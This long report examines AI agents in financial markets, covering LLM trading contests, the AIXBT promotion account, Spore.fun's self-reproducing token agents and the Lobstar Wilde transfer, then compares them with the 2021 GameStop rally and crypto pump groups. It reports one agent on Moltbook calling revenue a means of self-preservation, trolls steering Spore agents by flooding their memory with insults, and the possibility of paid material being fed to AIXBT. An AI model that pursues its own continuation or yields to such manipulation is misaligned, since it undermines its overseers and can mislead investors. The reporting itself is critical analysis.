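Alpha Arena, run by the start-up Nof1, was the only contest among the ten projects. In October 2025, Nof1 gave six AI models $10,000 each to trade crypto futures with borrowed money and no human help. Four lost heavily, with ChatGPT down 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The full results in Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) show that Alibaba's Qwen gained 22% and DeepSeek gained 5%. These results imply that the six models together turned $60,000 into about $43,000.

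A second round that winter used tokens tied to US technology stocks. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the round's 32 accounts made money and that the whole portfolio lost about a third. Grok 4.20 did best, making 158 trades in a contest where Qwen made 1,418. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that simply handing a model money to trade was "not a thing yet".

Results from 2026 are not much better. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), from a laboratory that builds trading agents, reports the largest live test. For 21 days in February and March, 3,505 accounts traded twelve memecoins with their users' real money, each through an agent running the same Qwen model. The median account kept 49% of its value, and 16.2% made a profit. Conditions were harsh, with a 2.3% fee on every trade and the weakest token periodically eliminated.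 In total, users withdrew 92% of the money they had deposited, a much smaller loss than the median account's, presumably because larger accounts did better.

These agents also behaved like a herd. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Owners who wrote concrete, numerical instructions were in profit 4.2 times as often as was typical. This fits the ElizaOS team's point about human input, although these owners may have differed in other ways.

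Barton and colleagues also followed a second group of agents from June to August 2026, most of them trading simulated money at live prices. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The agents would probably have done worse with real money, because their simulated trades did not move the price. In a separate test, the laboratory replayed 416 recorded situations to three leading models and found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions. The replay cost $204 with Claude Fable 5 and $8 with Qwen3.7-plus.

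AI agents have made money in some trading tests. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models traded mainly currencies on live data for six weeks from April 2026, with results ranging from almost +10% for Qwen to –15.1% for DeepSeek. Qian, Peng and colleagues concluded in *When Agents Trade* (2025) that agents can trade profitably in real time and often beat simply holding the asset. Their most consistent agent made 8.6% on shares of Tesla and 9.5% on shares of the drug company BioMarin. They also found that results depended heavily on the design of the agent around the model.

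However, a profit over a few weeks is weak evidence of skill. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested six small and mid-sized models on three past periods of the US stock market, in 91 runs. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In the median run, 78% of the return came from exposure to the market as a whole and to broad styles such as growth stocks. No run had a statistically significant return beyond what these exposures explain, and the agents' choices did no better than random stocks from the same sector.

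Wang also found a timing error that could inflate other people's results. A simple rule for trading on headlines appeared to earn 0.32% per trade when the test matched news to prices by date, because this let the rule trade on evening news at that afternoon's price. With the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade. The agents followed instructions reliably, so they would be useful to someone who already had a profitable strategy.

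The ElizaOS team's view therefore holds for the models in these tests, but the public record is incomplete. The most capable of those models, Claude Fable 5, dates from June 2026 and took part only in the replay. According to ThinkAdvisor, Alexander Izydorczyk, former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that anyone whose agents started to win would have good reason to keep quiet.

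### AIXBT, an agent that sold commentary

AIXBT, one of the ten profiled projects, is an X account with a purple frog as its character. It mostly talked about markets, and its token launched through Virtuals. Khemani (2025), in *Analyzing the performance, technical features and potential value accumulation path*, reported that it gained over 300,000 followers in under three months. It posted about a token or project every hour and answered more than 2,000 messages a day. Its token had a market capitalisation of over $400 million in January 2025. The token's only use was to unlock a research terminal for people who held more than $200,000 worth of it. The project's wallet held $3,393 in November 2025, according to Yu and colleagues.

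Limited evidence suggests that AIXBT's posts moved prices. Khemani examined a week of them and found surges, especially in AI tokens with a market capitalisation below $100 million, but most of the tokens were trading normally again within hours. The most striking case was PIPPIN, which rose by more than 600% after a post on 9 January. PIPPIN's founder had also just announced a new software framework, so the post may have caused only part of the rise. In an early BeInCrypto tally of 416 tokens that AIXBT had promoted, 48% then rose, and the average return was 19%. Since fewer than half rose, large gains in a minority of tokens must have produced that average.

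Neither source compares these tokens with similar ones that AIXBT didn't post about. That comparison matters because AIXBT seems to have chosen tokens that people on X were already discussing. It posted about MIRA when the price was already soaring, and it misdescribed the project. Some of the rises would have happened anyway. Still, a surge of a few hours gives existing holders time to sell.

Who could have done that depends on who chose the posts. Khemani was almost certain that software wrote the replies, because of their number, a public log of how it composed them, and an answer about English football that was a year out of date. The posts that promoted tokens were the hourly ones, which had no such log, and a person could have written them. Even if the model wrote every word, its developers controlled the information it received, and Khemani warned that a project could pay the developers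 to feed it favourable material.

AIXBT has a large audience, but CoinGecko lists its token at about $0.012. Someone who bought at the peak and held would have lost 98.7% of their money.

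## Spore.fun and Lobstar Wilde: agents with tokens of their own

Truth Terminal received its tokens as gifts, and Andy Ayrey decided what happened to them. In two other experiments, the software could spend from its own wallet, and its funds depended on a token named after it. Spore.fun, which started in December 2024, tied each agent's survival to the price of its token. Lobstar Wilde, which started in February 2026, got a token from strangers and within days gave away its whole holding, apparently by mistake.

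### How Spore.fun was meant to work

Marvin Tong and a team at Phala Network, which rents out computing power, built Spore.fun and described it as a "Hunger Games for AI agents". In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied the project's first months. They collected 17,214 posts that the original agent made on X between January and April 2025, traced the agents' transactions on the Solana blockchain and interviewed two of the developers.

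Each agent ran on ElizaOS inside a trusted execution environment, so in principle not even the hardware's owner could read its private keys or alter its code. When an agent started up, it launched a token on Pump.fun, opened an account on X and began posting to attract buyers. It was supposed to use its treasury to pay Phala rent for the computer it ran on.

An agent could reproduce if its token's fully diluted valuation (for these tokens, nearly the same as market capitalisation) reached $500,000. If the token did not reach that valuation within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was to shut itself down, and any money left over went to a communal treasury.

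To reproduce, the parent copied its settings, changed some at random, and started a child with a new wallet and token. The changes could affect how often the child posted, how its prompts were worded or how it managed its money. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) adds that a parent could have two children, and that holders of the parent's token voted on the children's traits and purpose.

Under Pump.fun's standard formula, a token valued at $500,000 would have had only about $40,000 in its pool, unless someone had deposited more. An agent that sold its own token to pay its rent would also have pushed down the price its survival depended on.

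### Fourteen agents in five generations

The original agent's token went on sale on 26 December 2024. The agent had two children, Adam and Eve, followed by six agents in the third generation, four in the fourth and one in the fifth, for a total of fourteen including the original. If Adam and Eve had each had two children, the third generation would have had four agents instead of six, so either the limit changed or a parent could reproduce more than once.

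By 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still running, after nearly five months. Hu and Rong don't give lifespans for the other thirteen. The survivor's token had a market capitalisation of $1.1 million, and its wallet held $114,072. The study doesn't break down that balance, some of which may have been the agent's own token at paper value. The study also doesn't report what the agent earned or paid in rent, so the balance is weak evidence that the agent covered its costs from its own income.

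The timing of the launch helped at first. One developer told Hu and Rong that the market was "so hot" that speculators poured money into the ADAM and EVE tokens almost as soon as they existed. But according to Jakobson, in *Pump.Fun Token Graduation Rate Plummets*, trading on Pump.fun peaked in January 2025, and by mid-March the share of its new tokens graduating to open trading had been below 1% for four weeks in a row. The later generations needed new buyers just as buyers were leaving, which probably explains much of the die-off.

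Sniper bots were the other big problem. Anyone can watch a wallet on a public blockchain, so the snipers watched the parents' wallets and bought up a child's token in the same block in which it launched. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out "Generation 1", by which they must mean the first attempts at producing children, since the original agent survived. The developers' first patch spread the launch money over seven candidate tokens and kept the one that snipers had bought least. Ordinary buyers of the other six complained that they had been cheated. A second patch had the agent create candidates one after another, abandon any that attracted suspicious buying, and publish a token's address only once the early buyers looked genuine.

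### What people still had to do

Phala, which sells the computing power the agents run on, advertises that they evolve "without human intervention". Hu and Rong's account does not support that claim. The developers supplied the agents' defences against snipers, and without their help the experiment might have ended at its first births. They also kept a kill switch that could shut down any agent.

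X could also stop an agent from operating. It capped accounts at 2,400 posts a day, required a verified phone number from users of its developer tools, and in April 2025 adopted a policy that let it suspend accounts it considered inauthentic. The original agent averaged about 140 posts a day, far below the cap, but it had no comparable way to reach buyers if X suspended its account. A sealed chip protects an agent's keys and code, but it can't prevent a suspension.

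Other users could interfere with the agents too. Everything people posted at an agent went into its memory and affected what it wrote later. Trolls found that an agent would start repeating an insult if they posted it often enough.

The agents' posts also changed how the project worked, though only because Tong chose to act on them. When a developer proposed letting the community contribute traits to the next generation, Adam posted that it wanted "no human-interaction features" in its descendants, while Eve welcomed the idea. The two had identical code, and Hu and Rong attribute the difference to chance and to the different conversations in their memories, not to any real intent. Tong nevertheless wrote different rules for each agent's descendants. Adam's would launch without protection from snipers, in the hope of a few spectacular successes among many failures. Eve's would accept human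 proposals, cap each person's contribution and set aside fixed shares of their treasuries for running costs and for the token's pool.

### How often new tokens succeed

People usually judge a Pump.fun token by whether it graduates to an ordinary pool. The most widely quoted graduation rate is wrong. It comes from a preprint on 832,941 launches that Arati Uday Kamat released in July 2026, which reported that only 0.198% graduated within 24 hours. News sites, exchange blogs and social media accounts repeated the number in many languages.

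Kamat withdrew the figure in September and explained the error in October, in *What Auditing 832,941 Pump.fun Launches Taught Me About Memecoin "Success"* (2026). Because new tokens kept arriving, the program that gathered the data followed most of them closely for only the first few minutes. It therefore recorded only very early graduations, and some tokens it labelled "timeout" graduated later. The true 24-hour rate was probably well above the figure.

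The revised preprint, *Auditing Collector-Generated Graduation Labels on Pump.fun* (2026), also reports a failed attempt at prediction. Kamat fitted a statistical model to 15 days of launches, and on those days it distinguished well between tokens with the two labels, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. On the next 14 days it scored 0.46. This suggests that patterns in past launches may not hold for later ones, but it doesn't prove that success is unpredictable, because the labels were faulty.

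Graduation rates also depend on the launchpad's own rules. According to The Block's *Pump.fun token graduation rate jumps after BOOST changes launch incentives* (2026), the rate reached 6.7% on one day in late July 2026, about eight times the June average, just after Pump.fun introduced BOOST. Before the change, about a fifth of the money that moved into a graduating token's pool stayed locked there permanently. Under BOOST, the launchpad uses that money to buy the token during its first five minutes of open trading, then destroys the tokens it bought. These purchases come after graduation, so they cannot cause it directly, but traders apparently bid harder beforehand because they knew a guaranteed buyer was coming.

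| Period | Share of new Pump.fun tokens that graduated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | below 2%, even at its peak | *The Memecoin Phenomenon* |
| Four weeks to mid-March 2025 | below 1% | Jakobson |
| September 2025 | 0.66% | Marino and colleagues |
| June 2026 | about 0.8% | The Block |
| Best day of late July 2026 | 6.7% | The Block |

Spore.fun's agents did much better than this. If the reproduction rule worked as Hu and Rong describe, at least four of the fourteen agents, including at least one in each of the first four generations, reached a valuation of $500,000. That is nearly ten times what a token needed to graduate in March 2025. However, the fourteen exclude the candidate tokens that the agents launched and abandoned, which inflates the success rate. The child agents also started with a well-known parent and a crowd of speculators waiting for them. An unknown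 agent launching its first token would probably have a success rate closer to those in the table.

### Lobstar Wilde and the 53 million tokens

Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee who had earlier led AI work at the coding start-up Cline, built Lobstar Wilde with OpenClaw, a toolkit for running AI agents. On 20 February 2026 he announced that he had given it a wallet with $50,000 in SOL. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the agent was supposed to turn this into $1 million. But in his own account, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash writes that he told the agent to be itself and have fun, and that it showed little interest in the money.

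The agent could trade, search the web and post on X, where it gained thousands of followers within hours. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR without being asked. They directed the token's trading fees to the agent's wallet and gave the agent about 5% of the supply. Like Truth Terminal, the agent did not have to launch a token itself, because some of its audience wanted one to exist.

After reading a book by Georges Bataille about squandering wealth, Lobstar Wilde began picking out people who begged for money in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to one of them and post a mocking comment. The comments entertained its followers, whose trades produced fees.

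That weekend a user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent sent him its entire holding of roughly 53 million LOBSTAR. ForkLog valued the tokens at about $250,000 and SolanaFloor at $441,000. Godbole (2026) valued them at roughly $450,000 in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*.

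The recipient got about $40,000. According to SolanaFloor, he sold all the tokens within about fifteen minutes, which would mean he received 9% of their paper value. If he had sold them all at once into a single pool, those figures would imply that the pool initially held only about $44,000 and that he took nine tenths of it. According to a report on the site of the crypto exchange MEXC, he sold only a portion, in which case he kept some tokens and the market was deeper than this.

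The story spread, and LOBSTAR's price rose. Its market capitalisation reached about $13 million within 24 hours, on $42 million of trading, and the tokens he had received were soon worth almost $550,000 on paper. CoinMarketCap recorded the token's highest price on 23 February. Four months later the price was 97.9% lower, and the market capitalisation was about $323,000. By then 53 million tokens were worth about $17,000, so the recipient did better by selling at once than he would have by holding until June.

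### Lost memory, a decimal error or a stunt

Pash blames a crash that began when the agent tried to use a tool with a name longer than 200 characters. The company supplying the language model then rejected every request that contained the faulty message. The agent did nothing for more than six hours, until Pash noticed and started a new session. Its personality and notes survived in files, but it lost whatever existed only in the old conversation, including its record of already owning about 52 million LOBSTAR.

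Pash then told the agent to catch up by reading the old logs. From them it learned that it had a habit of sending tokens to beggars, but not what its balance was. When it next bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, it checked the wallet afterward and saw 52 million tokens. It mistook them for the ones it had just bought and sent them all. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts, but this doesn't happen in a crash.

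A user on X called Branch suggested a simpler error, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, and misplaced the decimal point by three digits. Pash's explanation, that the agent mistook its balance for its latest purchase, fits better because it accounts for the agent sending its whole balance. A misplaced decimal point would have done that only by coincidence. Pash's explanation still requires the agent to have believed that $300 had bought over a thousand times more tokens than it could have.

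Some onlookers thought the transfer was a stunt to promote the token. They pointed out that the receiving wallet reportedly already held $50,000, though its owner was begging for $320. This is suspicious, but the owner could have made up the sick uncle without Pash's involvement. A stunt would also have cost little, since the agent had paid nothing for the tokens and they would have sold for far less than the headlines suggested, and the agent's wallet did profit from the publicity. But Pash's explanation is unusually detailed, and it makes both his engineering and the software he used look bad. An accident seems more likely, though the evidence for it comes mostly from Pash.

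### What the fees brought in and what they bought

Pash reports that the agent's wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, up from $50,000 three days earlier, even though it had given its LOBSTAR away. SolanaFloor attributes the rise to trading fees and renewed interest in the token. A gain of $250,000 would be about 0.6% of the $42 million of trading in the day after the transfer. Pump.fun pays creators between 0.05% and 0.95% after graduation, so the claim is plausible. However, neither source lists the wallet's contents, and some of them may have been hard to sell.

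This is a large income for three days, and it came from other people's trades rather than from the agent trading well. One of its biggest sources was a blunder. Insults aimed at the agent increased trading as much as praise did.

The agent then began paying people to do tasks. It paid about $500 each to a man who sat at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without his phone, a woman in Málaga who asked a stranger on a beach what she was waiting for, and a man in Utah who climbed a mountain and wrote about what he imagined was on the other side. It also disqualified three people for submitting fake evidence, such as AI-generated pictures. These tasks were harmless, and the agent could have paid for them out of Pash's original $50,000. Still, it found strangers, gave them instructions, checked their work and paid them, and Pash doesn't mention a human doing any of this for it.

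Income of this kind falls as fast as attention does. By June 2026, LOBSTAR's daily trading volume was down to about $57,000. If the wallet received 0.30% of each trade, the creator's share on Pump.fun before graduation, its daily income would have dropped from $126,000 at its peak to about $170. In the replay test by Barton and colleagues, decisions by Claude Fable 5 cost about 49 cents each, so $170 would buy nearly 350 a day, and many more from a cheaper model. A largely forgotten memecoin could perhaps still cover the cost of running an agent if a few people kept trading it, but it would pay for little else.

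Pump.fun has since built a tool for tokens linked to agents, but it mainly moves money from the agent to its token. According to The Defiant's *Pumpfun Launches Automated Buyback Tool for AI Agent Tokens*, the tool spends a share of an agent's revenue on buying and destroying the agent's token, which benefits the holders. The creator chooses the share and can claim the rest, along with the usual trading fees. A purchase requires at least $10 in revenue.

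Some agents have written about wanting an income. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) classified about 18% of the discussion on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as being about tokens, markets and profit. One agent described its dependence on human-paid subscriptions as a weakness and earning revenue as a means of self-preservation. Such a post is evidence that a model will produce this argument, but it doesn't show that the agent earned anything.

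In *OpenLife* (2026), six autonomous agents ran and talked on the chat service Discord for months without becoming self-sustaining. The paper attributes this both to the agents, which were poorly equipped for long stretches of self-directed work, and to the outside world, which offered them almost no way to earn money.

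## GameStop and the retail buying of 2021

In January 2021, the share price of GameStop, an American chain of video game shops, rose about 28-fold in under three weeks while hundreds of thousands of small investors bought the stock. It then fell by more than 86% in about a week. People wrote the posts that drew those buyers in, so the case illustrates what online attention could do to a large, regulated market before AI agents were involved.

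The GameStop episode is also the best-documented case of retail herding. US brokers and exchanges report their orders to a shared database, which staff at the SEC (2021) used for a report published that October. GameStop split each share into four in 2022, so current charts show the 2021 prices at a quarter of the figures below.

### From Gill's first posts to the peak

Keith Gill worked in financial education at the insurer MassMutual. In 2019 he began buying call options, which gave him the right to buy GameStop shares at a fixed price until a set date. He posted regular updates on his position on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum for risky bets, and later made YouTube videos as Roaring Kitty. According to a student paper (Catheline, 2022), Gill argued that GameStop's results were better than its share price implied, that a new generation of consoles was about to lift sales, and that the company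 was moving online.

Many professionals were instead betting that GameStop's price would fall. They sold the stock short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. According to *GameStop report from SEC sheds new light on meme stock mania* (Harty, 2021), the number of GameStop shares sold short hovered around 100% of all the shares in existence throughout 2020. The figure can pass 100% because whoever buys a borrowed share can lend it out again. Reddit users had noticed the heavy short selling by April 2020. If the price rose far enough, the short sellers would have to buy shares to limit their losses, which would push the price up further.

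For over a year, little came of this. Then, on 11 January 2021, GameStop named Ryan Cohen, co-founder of the online pet shop Chewy, to its board. The head of Citron Research, a firm that bet against the stock, called the retail investors buying it "the suckers at this poker game", which helped turn a stock tip into a feud. The prices in the table come from Catheline, Harty and a memo by Republican congressional staff, and are closing prices unless marked otherwise.

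| Date in 2021 | Price | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | about $17 (day's low) | – |
| 12 January | $20 | The day after Cohen's appointment |
| 25 January | $77 | More than 175 million shares changed hands |
| 26 January | almost double the day before | Elon Musk posted "Gamestonk!!" after the close |
| 27 January | $348 | Nearly 900,000 accounts traded the stock |
| 28 January | $483 (day's high), $193.60 | Robinhood and other brokers stopped customers buying |
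| 2 February | below $100 | Brokers still capped purchases |
| 23 February | $45 | A second rise began |
| 10 March | about $350 (day's high) | – |

At the start of January, about 10,000 accounts a day were trading GameStop. Many of the newcomers used Robinhood, a commission-free phone app. Its median account held less than $240, according to *The Chairwoman’s Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (2022), by the House Financial Services Committee's Republican staff.

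The brokers restricted trading because of the way the market settled trades. Shares and money changed hands two days after a purchase, and until then brokers had to keep deposits with a clearing house, which guarantees that trades go through. The deposits grow when prices swing. Early on 28 January, Robinhood received an automated notice that its deposit was about $3 billion short. Within hours it barred customers from buying GameStop and several other stocks but still let them sell. Many customers suspected that hedge funds had ordered the ban. The SEC's staff attributed the restrictions to the clearing house's deposit requirements, and the memo, which is partisan but based on internal messages, reports no evidence of collusion.

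The ban stopped new customers from buying the stock on the day its price peaked. Anyone who was depending on selling to them would have had hours to react.

### What pushed the price up

The simplest explanation is attention, in that people heard about the stock and bought it. The account numbers support this, and so does the spread of the buying to other companies. Price (2021) reported for Reuters that more than 100 stocks made unusually large moves in price or volume that month. On 27 January alone, the headphone maker Koss rose 480% and the cinema chain AMC rose 301%, both more than GameStop rose on any single day. Some hedge funds also noticed the rise and bought in to profit from it, so the buying was not purely retail.

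Short sellers who bought back shares also pushed the price up. Fortune (2021) quoted an estimate by the data firm S3 Partners that short sellers lost nearly $3 billion on 25 January alone. The SEC's staff found that accounts with large short positions bought heavily from 22 January. But their purchases were a small fraction of all buying, and the price kept climbing after this buying peaked. The staff concluded that "positive sentiment, not the buying-to-cover" had sustained the rise over several weeks.

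In *An Academic Critique of the SEC’s GameStop Report* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), Joshua Mitts of Columbia Law School and five co-authors disputed how the SEC staff had measured short covering. The staff had tracked trading accounts, although one customer can have several, and had left out accounts with smaller short positions. Because their data began on 24 December, they had to infer each position from trades after that date, so a fund that had sold short in early December and then waited would not have shown up as short. All of this could make short covering look smaller than it was. However, the critics had only public data and could not say how much larger the true figure might be.

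Nobody has produced a reliable percentage for how much of the price rise came from short covering. Short covering's share of trading volume doesn't measure its effect on the price, because day traders can pass the same shares back and forth many times without moving the price much, while a fund that has to buy will pay almost any price.

The March rise is better evidence that GameStop's price could rise sharply without a short squeeze. Catheline reports that short interest had fallen from around 140% in January, on the measure she uses, to 15% by 24 March. Yet the price had been back near $350 two weeks before that date.

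The remaining explanation is a gamma squeeze, in which option dealers push a share's price up by buying more of it to protect themselves as it rises. For example, a dealer who sells call options on 10,000 GameStop shares might buy 3,000 shares as protection. If the price rises, the options become more likely to pay out, so the dealer might need 6,000 shares, and buying the other 3,000 pushes the price up further. The SEC's staff found no evidence that this happened. Daily trading in GameStop options grew from $58.5 million on 21 January to $2.4 billion on 27 January, but the staff found that most of the growth was in puts, which are rights to sell, and that dealers were buying calls rather than selling them.

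Mitts and his co-authors replied that the type of option matters less than the hedging it leads to. A dealer that sells a put hedges by shorting shares, then buys some back as the price rises. Their estimates suggested that hedging accounted for much of the trading volume. Allen, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *Squeezing Shorts Through Social News Platforms*, also argued that options markets were central. The question is still open because it depends on dealers' overall positions, which aren't public.

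Short covering and hedging both amplify a price rise that other buying has started. In GameStop's case, much of that early buying seems to have come from people who had read about the stock.

### The committed group on Reddit

Several studies have examined whether the Reddit discussion came before the buying. In *The dynamics of the Reddit collective action*, Desiderio, Aiello and colleagues (2024) compared posts and trades over short intervals and found that increases in discussion preceded high trading volumes. They also added up the positions that users reported in their posts, and the total closely followed GameStop's market capitalisation. This match is less impressive if the positions were valued at the current price, because a rise in the price would then increase both numbers. The timing result is more informative, though news such as Cohen's appointment could have prompted the posts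 and, a little later, the trades.

A small group of Reddit users mattered most in the GameStop buying. Earlier theory and experiments had suggested that a tiny committed minority can sway a much larger population, so Lucchini and colleagues examined WallStreetBets from 27 November 2020 to 3 February 2021 in *From Reddit to Wall Street* (2021). They concluded that committed users had played a key part in setting off the buying. *Self-induced consensus of Reddit users to characterise the GameStop short squeeze* (2021) cites a study by Anand and Pathak that traced most of the forum's effect on the price to its 462 most influential posters. The paper also found that talk of GameStop had been growing well before January.

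So even a forum with millions of readers depended on a few hundred people, of whom Gill was the best known. But the 462 were identified after the event, and they may have become influential partly because the price was rising.

### What usually happens after a crowd buys

GameStop was an extreme case. The best evidence on ordinary ones comes from *Attention‐Induced Trading and Returns* (Barber, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used data on how many Robinhood customers held each stock between 2018 and 2020. The stocks that customers bought most heavily each day went on to return an average of 4.7 percentage points less over the next 20 trading days than the wider market would lead one to expect. A UC Davis summary, *What Effect is Brokerage Robinhood Having on Stock Market?*, reports a 9% reversal after the most extreme bursts of buying and says that short sellers profited by betting against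 these stocks.

Barber and colleagues used Robinhood's outages to check that attention was responsible. When the app stopped working, trading fell most in the stocks that were getting the most attention, which suggests that Robinhood's customers were unusually drawn to them. Part of the effect came from the app's design. The researchers had finished a first draft by October 2020, so GameStop can't have driven the result.

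A fall of 5% or even 9% is small compared with what memecoin buyers typically lose. If the fall roughly measures how much attention had inflated the price, drawing a crowd to a typical stock earns someone who already owns it only a few per cent, so they would need a large investment to make much money.

Unusually, GameStop was still trading at $100 to $150 in the first half of 2022, when analysts thought it was worth $20 to $25. Early buyers who didn't sell at the January 2021 peak had many later chances to sell at a profit, which holders of a fading memecoin rarely get.

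### Who turned the attention into money

Gill had put in about $53,000, and by late January 2021 his position was worth roughly $50 million. His account screenshots showed that about $13.8 million of that was cash from options he had already sold. He kept the rest while the price collapsed. Tens of millions of GameStop shares traded each day, so he could have sold those holdings for close to their paper value, unlike a large holder in a memecoin pool.

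Less famous early holders did well too. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2021) interviewed a 27-year-old WallStreetBets user who had paid $144,000 for about 6,900 shares. On the morning of 1 February, after reading that short interest had plunged, he sold all but one of them for more than $1.8 million. Professionals made some of the biggest trading gains. The investment firms Senvest and Mudrick Capital made hundreds of millions of dollars from GameStop and AMC, according to Catheline.

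Much of this money came from other professionals. The Republican memo puts short sellers' losses on GameStop in January at about $19 billion. One fund, Melvin Capital, lost 53% of its value that month and began to wind down in 2022. Unlike a memecoin, GameStop had some later buyers who bought because they had to, rather than in the hope of a further rise.

Late retail buyers still lost heavily. Someone who bought at the close on 27 January and sold on 2 February lost more than 70%. Some had treated holding the stock as a protest against Wall Street, which made them slower to sell and gave others more time to get out.

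GameStop itself received the largest sums of cash, though it had done little to attract the attention. It sold no new shares in January 2021, but it raised $551 million from 3.5 million shares in April and $1.13 billion from another 5 million in June. AMC had already raised about $305 million in January.

GameStop did the same when Gill returned to X in May 2024 after almost three years away. His first post was a drawing of a gamer leaning forward in a chair, and it didn't mention the company. The share price rose from about $17 to almost $49 in two trading days. GameStop then sold 45 million shares for $933 million, or about $21 each. On 7 June, hours before Gill was due to livestream, the company announced that it would sell up to 75 million more. The price fell 39% that day, which greatly reduced the value of Gill's holdings. He had recently revealed that he owned 5 million shares and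 a large number of options. The second sale raised $2.14 billion.

Those two sales brought in about sixty times what Gill's position had been worth at its 2021 peak. The cash stayed in the company, so shareholders who had overpaid at least owned part of a richer business. Memecoin buyers get nothing comparable when the coin's creator sells. An issuer also doesn't need a crowd to stay loyal, since it can sell whenever interest returns. *Grand Theft Kitty* (Kawa, 2026) mentions that GameStop swapped debt for new shares in August 2026 and the price plunged.

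### What an AI poster would have needed

Gill's posts were persuasive partly because he had shown his account on the forum since 2019, including when it was losing money and other users mocked him for it. An AI agent could post as patiently as he did, but it would need a person or company to hold the brokerage account, and readers would have to trust its screenshots. Crypto holdings are easier to verify because wallets are public.

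Gill's argument would probably be the easiest part for a current language model to reproduce. It rested on published accounts, the console cycle and short interest, which readers could look up. This use of public information also distinguishes Gill, who posted openly about a stock he said he liked, from organised pump groups and from the stock promoters whom prosecutors have accused of secretly selling to their followers.

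Catheline cites a congressional research report that listed four motives among the buyers: a belief that the stock was cheap, anger at Wall Street over the 2008 crash, nostalgia for the shops, and a wish to make hedge funds lose money. Only the first is an investment argument. The forum's members already shared the anger over 2008 before anyone exploited it. An agent could write about the crash, but it couldn't claim to have lived through it without lying. It would more likely use an existing grievance than create one.

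The timing was mostly luck. Gill did not arrange Cohen's appointment, Citron's insult or Musk's post, and he had no part in the spread of commission-free trading apps. The same ideas had circulated earlier to no effect. In March 2020 an article for Nasdaq described GameStop as the most heavily shorted stock in the market and speculated about "the greatest short squeeze of all time", though its author thought this unlikely. Short interest above 100% occurred only fifteen times in the 2010s, according to Catheline, and none of those cases is remembered like GameStop. WallStreetBets users have pitched many other stocks that never took off. An agent could pitch far more stocks than a person can and wait for one to catch on, but it would lose the reputation for conviction that set Gill apart.

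Gill can't repeat the effect at will. On 19 November 2026 he posted on X for the first time in almost two years, sharing a picture of the video game character Mario as a cat. GameStop rose 3% during the day, according to 吳 (2026), in *迷因股靈魂人物回歸發文 GameStop盤中聞訊上漲3%*. Kawa reports that Robinhood customers' net purchases of the stock reached 2.4% of their January 2021 peak, compared with as much as 83% during his 2024 return. The 2024 figure is from the best day of a longer comeback, so the comparison slightly exaggerates the drop. But small investors had money to spend that Thursday, which was Robinhood's second-biggest day ever for net purchases of individual stocks, and they put it into companies such as Advanced Micro Devices, SpaceX and Nvidia.

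His name can still affect the price, even when someone else uses it. In May 2026, someone apparently hacked his X account. Posts appeared there and then vanished, and GameStop's shares briefly jumped.

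## Crypto pump groups on Telegram and Discord

The organisers of a crypto pump group choose a coin, buy some of it, and then tell their followers to all buy at the same moment. On 10 June 2018, a group called Big Pump Signal sent its tens of thousands of followers on the messaging app Telegram the name of a coin, ChatCoin, without making any case for it as an investment. The price peaked about 17 seconds later, up roughly 55%, and was back near its starting level an hour after that.

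*A new wolf in town?* (Dhawan and Putniņš, 2020) reports that ChatCoin trading came to $2.69 million in the half hour after the message, but only $17,313 in the half hour before. If the organisers had made all of those earlier purchases and sold at the exact peak, they would have earned about $9,500 (a 55% gain on $17,313). They may also have bought coins on earlier days, but they are unlikely to have sold everything at the peak. Their profit was probably tiny compared with the trading they set off.

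### How far prices rose, and for how long

Several researchers have read these groups' messages and matched them to trading records. Li, Shin and Wang (2025), in *Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Schemes*, covered both ordinary exchanges and PancakeSwap, where people trade against liquidity pools. Xu and Livshits (2018), in *The Anatomy of a Cryptocurrency Pump-and-Dump Scheme*, estimated what organisers earned on four exchanges. The largest collection, in *An examination of the cryptocurrency pump-and-dump ecosystem* by Hamrick, Rouhi and colleagues (2021), includes pumps from both Discord and Telegram. In the longest-running study, *The Doge of Wall Street*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2021) followed more than 100 groups from the inside for three and a half years.

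| Study | Pumps | Price rise | Duration | Trading volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dhawan and Putniņš | 355, December 2017 to June 2018 | 65% on average | Peak after 8 minutes on average (median 1.5) | $350 million on pump days |
| Li and colleagues, exchanges | 500, May 2017 to August 2018 | Over 25% on average | Mostly gone after an hour | $300 million |
| Li and colleagues, PancakeSwap | 1,496, September 2020 to December 2021 | 114% from ten minutes before to one minute after | Reversal over one to two days | Up to 167 times normal |
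| Xu and Livshits | 412, June 2018 to February 2019 | Threefold in one case | Peak after 18 seconds in that case | $50 million in pump hours |
| Hamrick and colleagues | 3,421, January to June 2018 | Median 3.5% (Discord), 5.1% (Telegram) | Measured over 5 minutes | Not measured |
| La Morgia and colleagues | About 900, July 2017 to January 2021 | 159% in one case | Prices soon returned to normal | 5,176 bitcoin in the largest case |

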